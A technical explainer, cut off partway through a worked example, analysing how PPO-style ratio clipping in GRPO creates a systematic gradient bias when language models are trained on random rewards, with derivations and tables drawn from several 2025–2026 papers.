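# How ratio clipping biases GRPO training when rewards are random

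## GRPO, the clipped objective and random rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with a single numerical answer. The model writes several responses to the same problem, the program scores each one, and the training step makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. GRPO also limits how far a training step will push the probability of any one word. This safeguard, called clipping, comes from an older algorithm.

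Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, assigned rewards at random instead of checking answers, and a popular mathematics model still improved by a large margin. In the first version, from June 2025, they conjectured that clipping was responsible and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they name clipping as the explanation. In their account, random pushes up and down cancel on average, but clipping removes some of them, so the cancellation is incomplete. What remains is the clipping bias, the difference between the expected gradient with clipping and without it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that this bias explains the gains, arguing that it carries no meaningful learning signal.

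### Verifiable rewards and the policy gradient

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. A rollout is one complete response that the trainer samples from the policy for a training prompt.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, rollouts are scored by a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the variant that replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The function can be very simple. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, it returns 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and −1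 if not. Such a rule is harder to game than a reward model, but it is crude because it grades only the final answer of a derivation that may be thousands of tokens long.

To turn scores into changes in the model, trainers use the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common form, which for a language model reads:

g = average over tokens of [ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ) · Aₜ ]

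Here yₜ is the token at position t, hₜ is the prompt plus everything before that token, and π(yₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gives yₜ. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises the token's log-probability fastest. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the outcome was than some baseline. The update raises the token's probability if Aₜ is positive and lowers it if Aₜ is negative, with a strength proportional to the size of Aₜ.

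### The ratio and the clip

Sampling rollouts is slow, so trainers would like to get several updates out of each batch. The trouble is that after one update the policy is no longer the policy that wrote the rollouts. Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated steps on the plain formula are not well justified and often produce destructively large changes. Their algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), handles this by keeping a frozen copy of the model that produced the current batch, the old policy, and comparing each token's probability now with its probability then:

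ρₜ = π(yₜ | hₜ) / π_old(yₜ | hₜ)

The ratio ρₜ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy that generated it. If a token had probability 0.50 under the old policy and has 0.60 now, its ratio is 1.2. Multiplying the advantage by the ratio corrects for the data having come from a slightly different distribution, a standard technique called importance sampling. At the old policy, the ratio is exactly 1 and its gradient equals the gradient of log π(yₜ | hₜ), so the gradient of the new objective equals the plain policy gradient.

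On its own the ratio does nothing to keep the policy close to the old one. If a token has a positive advantage, the product ρₜ·Aₜ keeps growing for as long as its probability rises. PPO therefore maximises, for each token,

min( ρₜ·Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aₜ )

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged within the clip range, from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and replaces any ratio outside it with the nearer endpoint. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, and most later work keeps this value, so the range is usually 0.8 to 1.2. The objective then takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products.

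| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | kept |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | kept |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | removed |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | removed |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | kept |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | kept |

In the two "removed" rows, the minimum is a constant, 1.2 or −0.8, so the token contributes no gradient. The row with advantage +1 and ratio 1.5 shows the upper clip (clip-high in some papers), which removes the gradient when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1 + ε. The row with advantage −1 and ratio 0.5 shows the lower clip, or clip-low, which removes the gradient when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1 − ε. In both cases, the ratio has already moved more than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. A token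 whose ratio has moved against its advantage keeps its full gradient, however far outside the range it is. The objective takes the minimum because clipping alone would also remove the gradients that bring such tokens back.

A token's ratio can still move well past 1.2. Clipping removes the token's own contribution to the gradient once its ratio has left the range, but all tokens share the same parameters, so updates from other tokens can change that ratio.

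Clipping did stabilise training. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that 0 matched a random policy and 1 the best result on each task. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty on large changes. The second average was negative because training on one task left the policy much worse than random. Clipping was meant to prevent overly large steps when the advantages are informative, and these experiments did not involve language models or noisy rewards.

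### What GRPO changes

PPO gets its baseline from another network, which learns to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, dispenses with that network and compares rollouts with each other. For each prompt the trainer samples a group of G rollouts from the old policy and scores them. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

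Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

All the tokens of a rollout share that one number. The full objective is PPO's clipped term, averaged over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group:

J = average over i of [ average over t of min( ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ) ] − β·KL

The last term is a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from a fixed reference model. Shao and colleagues set β to zero and *DAPO* drops the term, so the clip is the only part of the objective that restrains the policy. Papers also differ on whether to average or sum over a rollout's tokens. This choice changes how much long responses count, but not which tokens' gradients the clip sets to zero.

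In a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. This follows Chen and colleagues in dividing by the group size G when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 gives advantages of ±0.87 instead, a smaller step in the same direction. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 gives the same advantages, because the normalisation removes both the shift and the scale.

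The size of each advantage depends on how rare success is within the group. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the one success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. In general, if K of the G rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success gets +√((G − K)/K) and each failure gets −√(K/(G − K)). When all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. *DAPO* drops such prompts and samples replacements.

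### Random rewards

A random reward is 1 with a fixed probability γ and 0 otherwise, drawn independently of the response and the reference answer. Shao and colleagues used γ = 0.5 in their main experiments and report similar improvements, at varying speeds, for 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001. With γ = 0.001, all 16 rollouts in a group receive a reward of 0 about 98% of the time, so only about one of the 64 groups in a batch has nonzero advantages. At γ = 0 every advantage is zero, and the model did not change.

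The advantages in a group always sum to zero, because each is measured from the group's mean reward. With true rewards, the model can still learn because a correct response tends to score above the mean and a wrong one below it, so a response's expected advantage depends on its content. When rewards are coin flips, content has no effect on the reward, so every response in the group has the same expected advantage. Since the advantages sum to zero, that expected advantage must be zero.

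Suppose exactly one of the four rollouts in the group is rewarded. Any particular rollout has a 1/4 chance of being the rewarded one, with advantage +1.73, and a 3/4 chance of being unrewarded, with advantage −0.58, so its average advantage is zero. If two are rewarded, its advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If three are rewarded, its advantage is +0.58 with probability 3/4 and −1.73 with probability 1/4. The average is zero in each case, so it doesn't depend on γ, which only changes how often each case occurs. Chen and colleagues prove the stronger result that for γ = 0.5 the whole distribution of the advantage is symmetric around zero, so a positive advantage of any given size is exactly as likely as a negative one of the same size. At other values of γ, the average is still zero but the distribution is not symmetric. When rewards are rare, for example, a rollout occasionally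 gets a large positive advantage and frequently gets a small negative one.

When a model is usually right, most random rewards go to correct answers, but so do most penalties, as Shao and colleagues point out. The model's accuracy therefore doesn't explain why random rewards would reinforce correct answers. If the model gets 12 of its 16 rollouts right on some prompt, and each rollout has a 50% chance of being rewarded, then on average 6 correct rollouts are rewarded and 6 penalised, while 2 wrong ones are rewarded and 2 penalised. The upward and downward pushes on correct answers balance. Lowering γ makes rewards rarer, but the balance remains because the rewarded rollouts get larger advantages that exactly offset the more numerous penalties.

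Under random rewards, the unclipped update is zero on average, but not in every batch. In one batch, correct rollouts may happen to get higher rewards, or long ones, or ones that begin with a particular word, and the policy will shift towards them. The next batch may well reverse the shift. This noise can move the policy some distance, but a large and repeatable improvement requires an effect that pushes the policy in the same direction each time.

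### Several updates per batch

The clip can supply such a push only if the trainer makes more than one update per batch, a detail that papers tend to leave to an appendix. The clip acts only on tokens whose ratio has left the clip range, and at the first update on a fresh batch every ratio is 1 because the current and old policies are still the same model. If the trainer samples new rollouts after every update, the clip never has any effect. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) train this way in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* and note that the clipped objective then has exactly the plain gradient. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, also made a single update after each round of sampling, so its clip had no effect either.

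Later recipes mostly make several updates from each batch of rollouts. *DAPO* samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and makes 16 updates before sampling again. The training of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, also split each batch of 8,192 outputs into 16 parts and went through them once, but its first stage set ε to 10. Taken literally, this gives a clip range of −9 to 11. The lower clip can then never act, because a ratio cannot be negative, and the upper clip acts only when a token has become more than 11 times as likely as when it was sampled. Making several updates per batch makes clipping possible, but how much occurs also depends on the width of the clip range.

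Shao and colleagues used ε = 0.2 and a smaller batch. They sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, 1,024 in all, and made a gradient update after every 128, so one pass through the batch takes eight updates. For the first 128 rollouts, all ratios are 1 and the clip activation rate, the share of tokens in an update whose gradient the clip removes, is zero. That update shifts the policy a little. The next 128 rollouts come from the same old policy, but their tokens now have slightly different probabilities than when they were sampled. By the last 128, the policy is seven updates away from the policy that generated them, and some ratios will have left the clipping range. After the eighth update, the trainer replaces the old policy with the current one and samples 1,024 new rollouts, so every ratio starts again from 1.

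In a single pass, each rollout is used only once, so a token's own reward cannot have affected its ratio before its update. If the ratio differs from 1 by then, earlier updates on other rollouts changed it. The spread of the ratios depends on the size and number of the steps. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) uses the variance of the ratios to measure how far training has moved from the policy that generated the data. It finds that more updates per batch can reverse whether likely or unlikely tokens dominate the gradient that remains after clipping.

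Shao and colleagues ran this schedule on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

Random rewards raised that score by 21.4 points, nearly three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from true rewards. Without clipping, the gradients from random rewards average to zero.

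## Why the expected update is not zero

Clipping breaks this cancellation because, outside the clip range, it removes pushes in one direction and keeps those in the other. In an appendix to the June 2025 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues calculate the average of the remaining pushes and find that it points back towards the clip range. The calculation works for every γ, but it assumes that a token's ratio is independent of its rollout's advantage. This assumption is reasonable for their training schedule and wrong for some others.

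### Without clipping

For a single token with ratio ρ and advantage A, the unclipped objective is ρ·A. The trainer treats A as a constant, so the gradient is A·∇ρ, where ∇ρ points in the direction of parameter change that raises ρ fastest. The old policy is frozen, so ρ changes only through the current policy's probability for the token, π(yₜ | hₜ), and so ∇ρ = ρ·∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ).

A random reward does not depend on the response. The advantage is therefore independent of which tokens the response contains and of how far their ratios have moved. For independent quantities, the average of a product is the product of the averages. Writing E for the average over prompts, rollouts and reward draws:

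E[ A·∇ρ ] = E[A] · E[∇ρ] = 0 · E[∇ρ] = 0

Dividing by the rollout's length, as GRPO does, doesn't change the result, because the length doesn't depend on the reward either. Groups with identical rewards don't change it, since all their advantages are zero.

When rewards are random, the bias comes from the clip, not from using rollouts written by an older policy. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) shows that without clipping, a ratio computed over the whole response corrects exactly for the older policy, as long as the advantage doesn't depend on which policy wrote the response. GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token, which corrects less completely because it ignores changes in the probability of the preceding text. With random rewards, this doesn't bias the update because the formula multiplies the average of ∇ρ by zero, whatever that average is.

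### The three ratio regions

With clipping, the objective for the token is min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ). It simplifies differently for positive and negative advantages.

When A is positive, it factors out of the minimum, leaving A·min(ρ, 1 + ε), so the lower clipping bound has no effect. The gradient is A·∇ρ when ρ is below 1 + ε and zero when ρ is above it.

If A is negative, taking it out turns the minimum into a maximum, which leaves A·max(ρ, 1 − ε). Now the upper end has no effect. The gradient is A·∇ρ while the ratio is above 1 − ε, and zero below it. (Exactly at an edge the derivative does not exist, and Shao and colleagues set it to zero.)

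The next step is to average over the reward draws. Let μ be the mean positive part of the advantage, meaning its average when every negative advantage counts as zero:

μ = P(A > 0) · E[ A | A > 0 ]

The overall average of A is zero, so the negative advantages must contribute −μ. Because the advantage is independent of the ratio, the same μ applies in all three regions:

| Ratio | From positive advantages | From negative advantages | Expected gradient |
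|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 − ε | +μ·∇ρ | 0 (removed) | +μ·∇ρ |
| from 1 − ε to 1 + ε | +μ·∇ρ | −μ·∇ρ | 0 |
| above 1 + ε | 0 (removed) | −μ·∇ρ | −μ·∇ρ |

Inside the clipping range, the upward and downward pushes still cancel. Below the range, clipping leaves only the upward pushes, which raise the ratio, and above it, only the downward pushes, which lower it. Without clipping, the expected gradient would be zero everywhere, so the clipping bias in the last column is the entire expected gradient.

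The June 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues has a misprint in the list that combines positive and negative advantages. Two lines cover a negative advantage with the ratio below 1 − ε, one with zero gradient and one with the full gradient. The full-gradient line should be for ratios above 1 − ε. The paper's separate treatment of negative advantages has the correct condition, and its final formula is also correct, so the misprint does not affect the result.

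Later papers on other questions confirm these conditions. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) derives the gradient of a clipped objective that uses one ratio for each whole response, and a response with a negative reward still keeps its gradient when its ratio is above the lower limit. *KLip-PPO* (2026) likewise divides samples outside the clipping range by whether the clip suppresses their gradient or lets it pass. When rewards are random, chance determines whether a given token outside the range keeps its gradient. The clipping bias is the average of the gradients that pass, because the clip has suppressed the gradients that would have offset them.

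The bias comes from the minimum in PPO's objective. If the objective used only the clipped product, tokens with ratios outside the clipping range would have no gradient, whether their advantage was positive or negative. The expected gradient would then be zero outside the range, as it is inside. But the minimum keeps the gradient for tokens whose probability has moved against their advantage, so the expected gradient outside the range is not zero even when the advantage is noise.

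### Distance to the clip range

Applying the same cases to the objective itself gives a more compact result. Positive advantages contribute μ·min(ρ, 1 + ε) on average, and negative ones contribute −μ·max(ρ, 1 − ε). Their sum is

E[ objective ] = −μ · D(ρ)

where D(ρ) is the distance from the ratio to the clip range. It is zero inside the range, ρ − (1 + ε) above it and (1 − ε) − ρ below it.

A group of four with two rewarded rollouts makes a convenient check, because the advantages are then +1 and −1 with equal probability and μ is 0.5. With ε = 0.2:

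| Ratio | Objective if A = +1 | Objective if A = −1 | Average | Slope of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.05 | +0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | −1.3 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

The ratios 0.7 and 1.3 are each 0.1 outside the clipping range, and 0.5 times 0.1 gives the 0.05. The trainer maximises the objective, so on average it raises the ratio at 0.7 and lowers it at 1.3. At 1.0 the average objective is flat, and individual batches move the token's probability up or down at random.

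The expected objective is flat for ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 and falls linearly on either side. The bias therefore has no effect on a token while its ratio is inside this range, although Shao and colleagues describe it as discouraging the model from leaving. Once the ratio is outside, the bias pushes it back to the edge of the range, but not all the way to 1.

Each slope is constant, so it is the same at a ratio of 2 as at 1.3. The gradient with respect to the token's log-probability still scales with the ratio, because ∇ρ = ρ·∇ log π. The expected gradient is −2μ·∇ log π at a ratio of 2 and +0.5μ·∇ log π at 0.5. Measured this way, the correction is four times as strong for a token that has doubled in probability as for one that has halved.

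Research on unreliable answer checking leads to the same formula. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write code and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiments, they swapped passes and failures throughout a group with probability p, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group but leaves its size unchanged. They show that a token's objectives at advantages A and −A add up to −|A|·D(ρ). At p = 1/2 the two signs are equally likely, so the expected objective is −|A|·D(ρ)/2. The average of |A| is 2μ, since positive and negative advantages contribute μ each, so averaging over groups again gives −μ·D(ρ).

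The two derivations make slightly different assumptions. Plesner and colleagues hold the rollouts and the advantage's size fixed, and average only over the coin flip that decides whether to invert. Random rewards fit this setup only at γ = 0.5, where the advantage is distributed symmetrically around zero. Shao and colleagues' derivation also applies at other values of γ because it assumes only that the average advantage is zero.

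Plesner and colleagues also cover rewards that are only partly random. For any p, the expected objective is

(1 − 2p) · (objective with correct rewards) − p·|A|·D(ρ)

With p = 0.1, for example, the model trains on the original objective scaled by 0.8, plus a pull towards the clip range with weight 0.1·|A|. This kind of noise produces the pull at any level. At p = 1/2, where rewards are coin flips, only the pull remains.

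### The size of μ

The constant μ sets the strength of the pull, and it depends on γ and the group size. If K of the G rollouts earn a reward, each of them has an advantage of √((G − K)/K). Averaged over the whole group, the positive part is

(K/G) · √((G − K)/K) = √(K·(G − K)) / G

To get μ, average this over the number of rewarded rollouts, which follows a binomial distribution with G draws and probability γ. The expression can't exceed 0.5, a value it reaches when exactly half the group is rewarded. For γ = 0.5, Chen and colleagues give a formula for the average of |A|, which is twice μ, and obtain 0.967 for groups of 16. That puts μ at 0.48. The same calculation for other values of γ gives:

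| γ | μ for groups of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0 |

Moderate changes in γ have little effect on μ. Moving from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers μ by less than a tenth, and μ is the same at γ and 1 − γ. At γ = 0.001, μ is about 125 times smaller than at 0.5, mostly because about 98% of groups contain no reward. In a group with exactly one rewarded rollout, the positive part of the advantage averages 0.24, about half the value of μ at γ = 0.5.

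When rewards are that rare, the one rewarded rollout in a group of sixteen has an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen have −0.26 each. A token above the clipping range gets frequent small downward pushes, while a token below it gets a large upward push one time in sixteen. These pushes are equal and opposite on average, but the upward pushes are much noisier.

A lower γ also reduces the bias indirectly, because clipping has no effect until a ratio leaves the clipping range. In a batch of 64 groups at γ = 0.001, the chance that at most one group has unequal rewards is about 73%. With plain gradient steps and no momentum, clipping could not act in such a batch. All ratios are still 1 when the first informative group is processed, and no later group supplies a gradient to clip. Both effects suggest that the clipping bias is far weaker at γ = 0.001, which does not fit well with the similar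 gains that Shao and colleagues report at that value.

Plesner and colleagues point out that Adam, the optimiser they used, rescales gradients according to their recent history. A gradient that is consistently 125 times smaller therefore needn't produce steps that are 125 times smaller. So μ is a poor guide to how far the parameters move, even though it is a reliable guide to the expected gradient.

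Chen and colleagues base their objection to the clipping account partly on a different size comparison, between the unclipped objective, summed over a rollout's tokens, and the upper clip's correction to it. They calculate that the unclipped sum is at least 17 times as large as the correction in average absolute value, assuming 16 rollouts per group, 4,096 tokens per rollout and a ratio above the upper limit for 0.1% of tokens.

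That comparison is weaker than it looks because the unclipped sum is almost pure noise. The sum is positive for a rollout with a positive advantage and negative for one with a negative advantage, so it shrinks as the trainer averages over more rollouts, while a bias stays the same size. If the bias were a seventeenth of the noise in one rollout, it would match the noise in an average over about 17², or 300, independent rollouts, which is fewer than the 1,024 in a batch. The bias may be much smaller than a seventeenth, since Chen and colleagues calculate only an upper limit.

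The correction they measure also differs from the actual clipping bias, because it applies the upper clip to negative advantages as well as positive ones, whereas PPO's minimum leaves the objective unclipped there when the advantage is negative. With random rewards and independent ratios, this correction averages exactly zero. Its absolute size still bounds the real bias, but it can't show whether that bias accumulates over training.

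### A pull back, without a preferred direction

The formula −μ·D(ρ) depends on a token only through its ratio, so it has the same value for a token from a correct solution and one from a wrong solution if their ratios are equal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) proves more generally that random rewards carry no information about correctness into training. Any benefit must come from what the model already tends to do, combined with how the update changes it.

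The direction of the pull depends on which way the ratio has already moved. Suppose the early updates in one batch happen to favour responses that open with a particular word, and the word's ratio rises to 1.3. The later updates in that batch will, on average, push its probability down. If the early updates in another batch lower the ratio to 0.7, the later ones will, on average, push the probability up. If both cases are equally common and the ratios move equally far, the expected changes in the ratio cancel over many batches. The expected update is therefore nonzero once some tokens have left the range, but this alone doesn't shift the policy in the long run.

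Clipping has a lasting effect only if some tokens' ratios cross one edge of the clipping range more often than the other, or go further beyond it. Shao and colleagues argue that this happens, and that the imbalance favours tokens that already have high probability under the model. Their argument requires facts about how probabilities move that are not in the derivation, and Mao and colleagues still describe it as a conjecture.

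The centre of the pull also moves, because each new batch resets the ratios to 1. Clipping then pulls the policy towards its position at the start of that batch, and no longer counteracts movement left over from earlier batches. The policy can therefore drift arbitrarily far from the original model over a few hundred batches, as long as it doesn't move too far within any one of them.

Unlike the clipping bias, the KL penalty in GRPO's full objective always pulls the policy towards the same fixed reference model. Clipping does not remove the penalty's gradient, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* shows with a formula for a similar objective. Keeping the penalty therefore adds a second source of nonzero expected updates under random rewards. Shao and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero, so clipping is the only such source in their objective.

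### When ratio and advantage are not independent

The derivation multiplies averages, assuming that a token's ratio is independent of its rollout's advantage. This is a good assumption in a single pass through the batch, because a rollout's reward has not yet influenced its ratios. The result is exact conditional on the policy at each update.

This assumption requires all the rollouts in a group to enter the same update. Shao and colleagues define their mini-batch by the number of prompts, so each update in their configuration uses eight complete groups. If a trainer shuffled the rollouts and spread a group over several updates, the assumption would hold only approximately, because the advantages in a group sum to zero and are therefore negatively correlated. The correlation between any two advantages is only −1/15 for groups of 16, but rollouts for the same prompt often share their opening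 tokens, so an update on one would shift the ratios of the others.

The failure is much more serious when the trainer goes through the same batch several times, because after the first pass a rollout's own reward has already changed its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a token's advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first pass raises its ratio to 1.3 in the first case and lowers it to 0.7 in the second. Every token at 1.3 then has a positive advantage and every token at 0.7 has a negative one, so on the second pass the clip removes the gradient in both cases and there is no pull back toward 1. The derivation would instead predict a downward push at 1.3, because it assumes that half the tokens there have negative advantages.

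The unclipped average changes too. If ∇ log π is about the same in both cases, the second pass without clipping gives

½·(+1)·1.3·∇ log π + ½·(−1)·0.7·∇ log π = 0.3·∇ log π

which is not zero. In a single pass, the clipping bias and the expected gradient are the same thing. Here they come apart: the bias is −0.3·∇ log π, and the expected gradient with clipping is zero. The example is extreme, since updates on other rollouts also move the ratio and weaken the link with the token's own reward. Plesner and colleagues attach the same warning to their version of the formula, noting that when a trainer reuses a batch, later policies depend on the particular errors in its rewards.

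Their experiments also violate a more basic requirement, that the reward be independent of the response. At p = 0.5 the test results carry no information on average, but a response without a code block still receives a fixed penalty of −0.25. Responses with a code block therefore have a higher expected advantage, and the unclipped gradient no longer averages to zero. In those runs, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B model scored 0.355 on average near the end of training, compared with 0.890 with correct rewards, and the four runs differed widely. The penalty and the clip both act in these runs, so we can't isolate the effect of clipping from these scores.

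Shao and colleagues' single-pass experiments with random rewards come much closer to the conditions of the derivation.

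## Why the bias can favour tokens that are already likely

The clipping bias can shift the policy in the long run only if it pushes more in one direction than the other. Shao and colleagues write in a summary for the 2026 ICML conference that the bias can amplify behaviours that are already very likely after the model's initial training.

The word "asymmetric" has two meanings in research on clipping. It can describe lower and upper limits that are unequally far from 1, such as 0.8 and 1.28 in *DAPO*. Shao and colleagues used limits equally far from 1, at 0.8 and 1.2, and by "asymmetric" they mean that these limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently.

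### A limit that likely tokens cannot reach

Shao and colleagues compare two tokens at ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the limit beyond which the bias would push it down. They conclude that the bias on this token is nonnegative and therefore raises its probability. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has limits at 0.016 and 0.024, so a rise of less than half a percentage point takes it past the upper limit, where the bias pushes it down.

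The upper limit (1 + ε)·π_old exceeds 1 when π_old is greater than 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.83 for ε = 0.2. A token above this cutoff cannot pass the upper limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1. *DCPO* (2025), which proposes limits that vary with a token's probability, has the same cutoff. Its upper limit is looser than the fixed one when π_old is below 1/(1 + ε) and equal to it otherwise. The lower limit, (1 − ε)·π_old, has no such cutoff. It always lies between zero and π_old, so any token's probability can fall below it.

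Tokens with a probability above 0.83 are very common. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often a single token dominates when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solves grade-school math problems. Before training, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions and at least 0.7 at 88% of them, so the share above 0.83 was between those two figures. After 360 training steps, the figures were 92% and 97%. At most positions, the model therefore has one token that cannot reach its upper limit and many less likely tokens that can. This may help explain why clipping was so rare when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, where the clip activation rate never exceeded 0.2%.

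Chen and colleagues also make the argument in terms of how much a token's probability can increase. Before reaching its upper limit, it can increase by at most ε·π_old, an increase of 0.17 for the likely token and 0.004 for the unlikely one. The likely token can actually gain only 0.15, because its probability then reaches 1. *BandPO* (2026) likewise points out that fixed ratio limits make the permitted change proportional to the old probability.

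### The original observation in DAPO

The idea comes from *DAPO*, which used true rewards and addressed a different problem. In its first runs with PPO and GRPO, the model's responses to some prompts soon became nearly identical. *DAPO* suggests that the upper clip was the cause. At ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it loses its gradient. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, so the clip doesn't stop it from rising to 0.999. *DAPO* also reports that the tokens affected by the upper clip had an average probability below 0.2.

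With true rewards, an unlikely token that tends to lead to correct answers has a positive advantage on average, and the upper clip limits how much its probability rises. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, quotes the passage from *DAPO* and tentatively suggests that something similar happens with random rewards. But with random rewards no token has a positive advantage on average, so there is no average rise for the clip to limit. The clip matters only because it removes upward pushes that would have offset downward ones.

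*DAPO* also suggests a possible objection. It raises only the upper limit because, it predicts, loosening the lower one would drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. If this is right, the lower clip protects unlikely tokens, and any account of the bias has to weigh that protection against the effect of the upper clip.

"Unlikely" here means unlikely at that point in the text, even if the word itself is very common. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens that the upper clip acted on most often at step 50 of a GRPO run with true rewards on *DAPO*'s training problems. They include "the", "1", "Let", "Wait" and "Since". The list counts occurrences, so common words will dominate it. Still, words like "Wait" and "Instead" often begin a new step in a solution, where the model has several reasonable ways to continue.

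### Why "nonnegative" does not mean "upward"

The example of Shao and colleagues has a gap, because the bias on the 0.85 token is nonnegative but exactly zero unless the token's probability falls below 0.68. If the probability stays between 0.75 and 0.95 during a batch, the token's own clip has no effect. If it falls below 0.68, the bias pushes it back up only to 0.68, well short of its starting value of 0.85.

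For the 0.02 token, the bias pushes the probability down after it rises above 0.024 and up after it falls below 0.016. Shao and colleagues mention both limits, then argue that penalties are more likely for this token than for the 0.85 token. That is true, since the 0.85 token gets no downward pushes, but it doesn't show that the 0.02 token becomes less likely. That depends on how the 0.02 token's own downward and upward pushes compare.

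The bias can also push the likely token's probability down. Probabilities sum to 1, so if the likely token rises from 0.85 to 0.89, the other tokens together fall from 0.15 to 0.11. Their combined ratio is then 0.73, so at least some of them must be below the clip range. The bias pushes those tokens up, which takes probability away from the likely token.

So an unreachable upper limit is not enough to make the bias favour likely tokens. The bias can still favour them if unlikely tokens cross their upper limit more often than their lower one, or get a stronger push when they cross the upper one.

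### How far a token must move

A comparison of the two limits has to start from how a model produces probabilities. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Raising one token's logit by an amount Δ, with the others fixed, multiplies its odds π/(1 − π) by e^Δ. For ε = 0.2, this gives the following distances:

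| Old probability | Lower limit | Logit change to reach it | Upper limit | Logit change to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | −0.98 | 1.02 | impossible |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | −0.61 | 0.84 | +0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.60 | +0.41 |
| 0.13 | 0.104 | −0.25 | 0.156 | +0.21 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | −0.23 | 0.024 | +0.19 |

The logit of the token with probability 0.85 has to fall by almost one unit before its own clip has any effect. That is about five times the change that takes the token with probability 0.02 to its upper limit. This fits the remark in Interconnects that ratios move more for tokens with lower probability.

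The upper limit is nearer for a token with probability below one half, and the lower limit is nearer for a token above one half. The switch comes at exactly one half for any ε, because setting the two distances equal gives ε²·(1 − π)² = ε²·π². If noise moves logits up and down equally, a token below one half will cross its upper limit more often than its lower one, so the bias will push it down more often than up. A token above one half will cross its lower limit more often, so the bias will push it up more often than down.

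This comparison supports the claim better than the 1.02 limit does, because it uses both limits for the same token. It also applies to tokens with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.83, which can reach both limits.

That matters for writing code, the behaviour at the centre of *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions before training, although it couldn't run it, and in more than 90% after training on spurious rewards. Suppose that a single token decided between code and ordinary prose, with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. The code token's upper limit would be 0.78, which it could reach, unlike the 0.85 token in the earlier example. The bias would still favour code slightly, because the prose token would reach its upper limit with a logit change of +0.30 but its lower limit only with a change of −0.33. In a real model the choice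 differs between prompts and involves many tokens, so some individual choices are probably more lopsided than 65 to 35.

### A three-token example

The table above shows the effect of moving one logit at a time. To see how the pushes combine, take a vocabulary of three tokens with old probabilities 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02. These numbers are invented for illustration.

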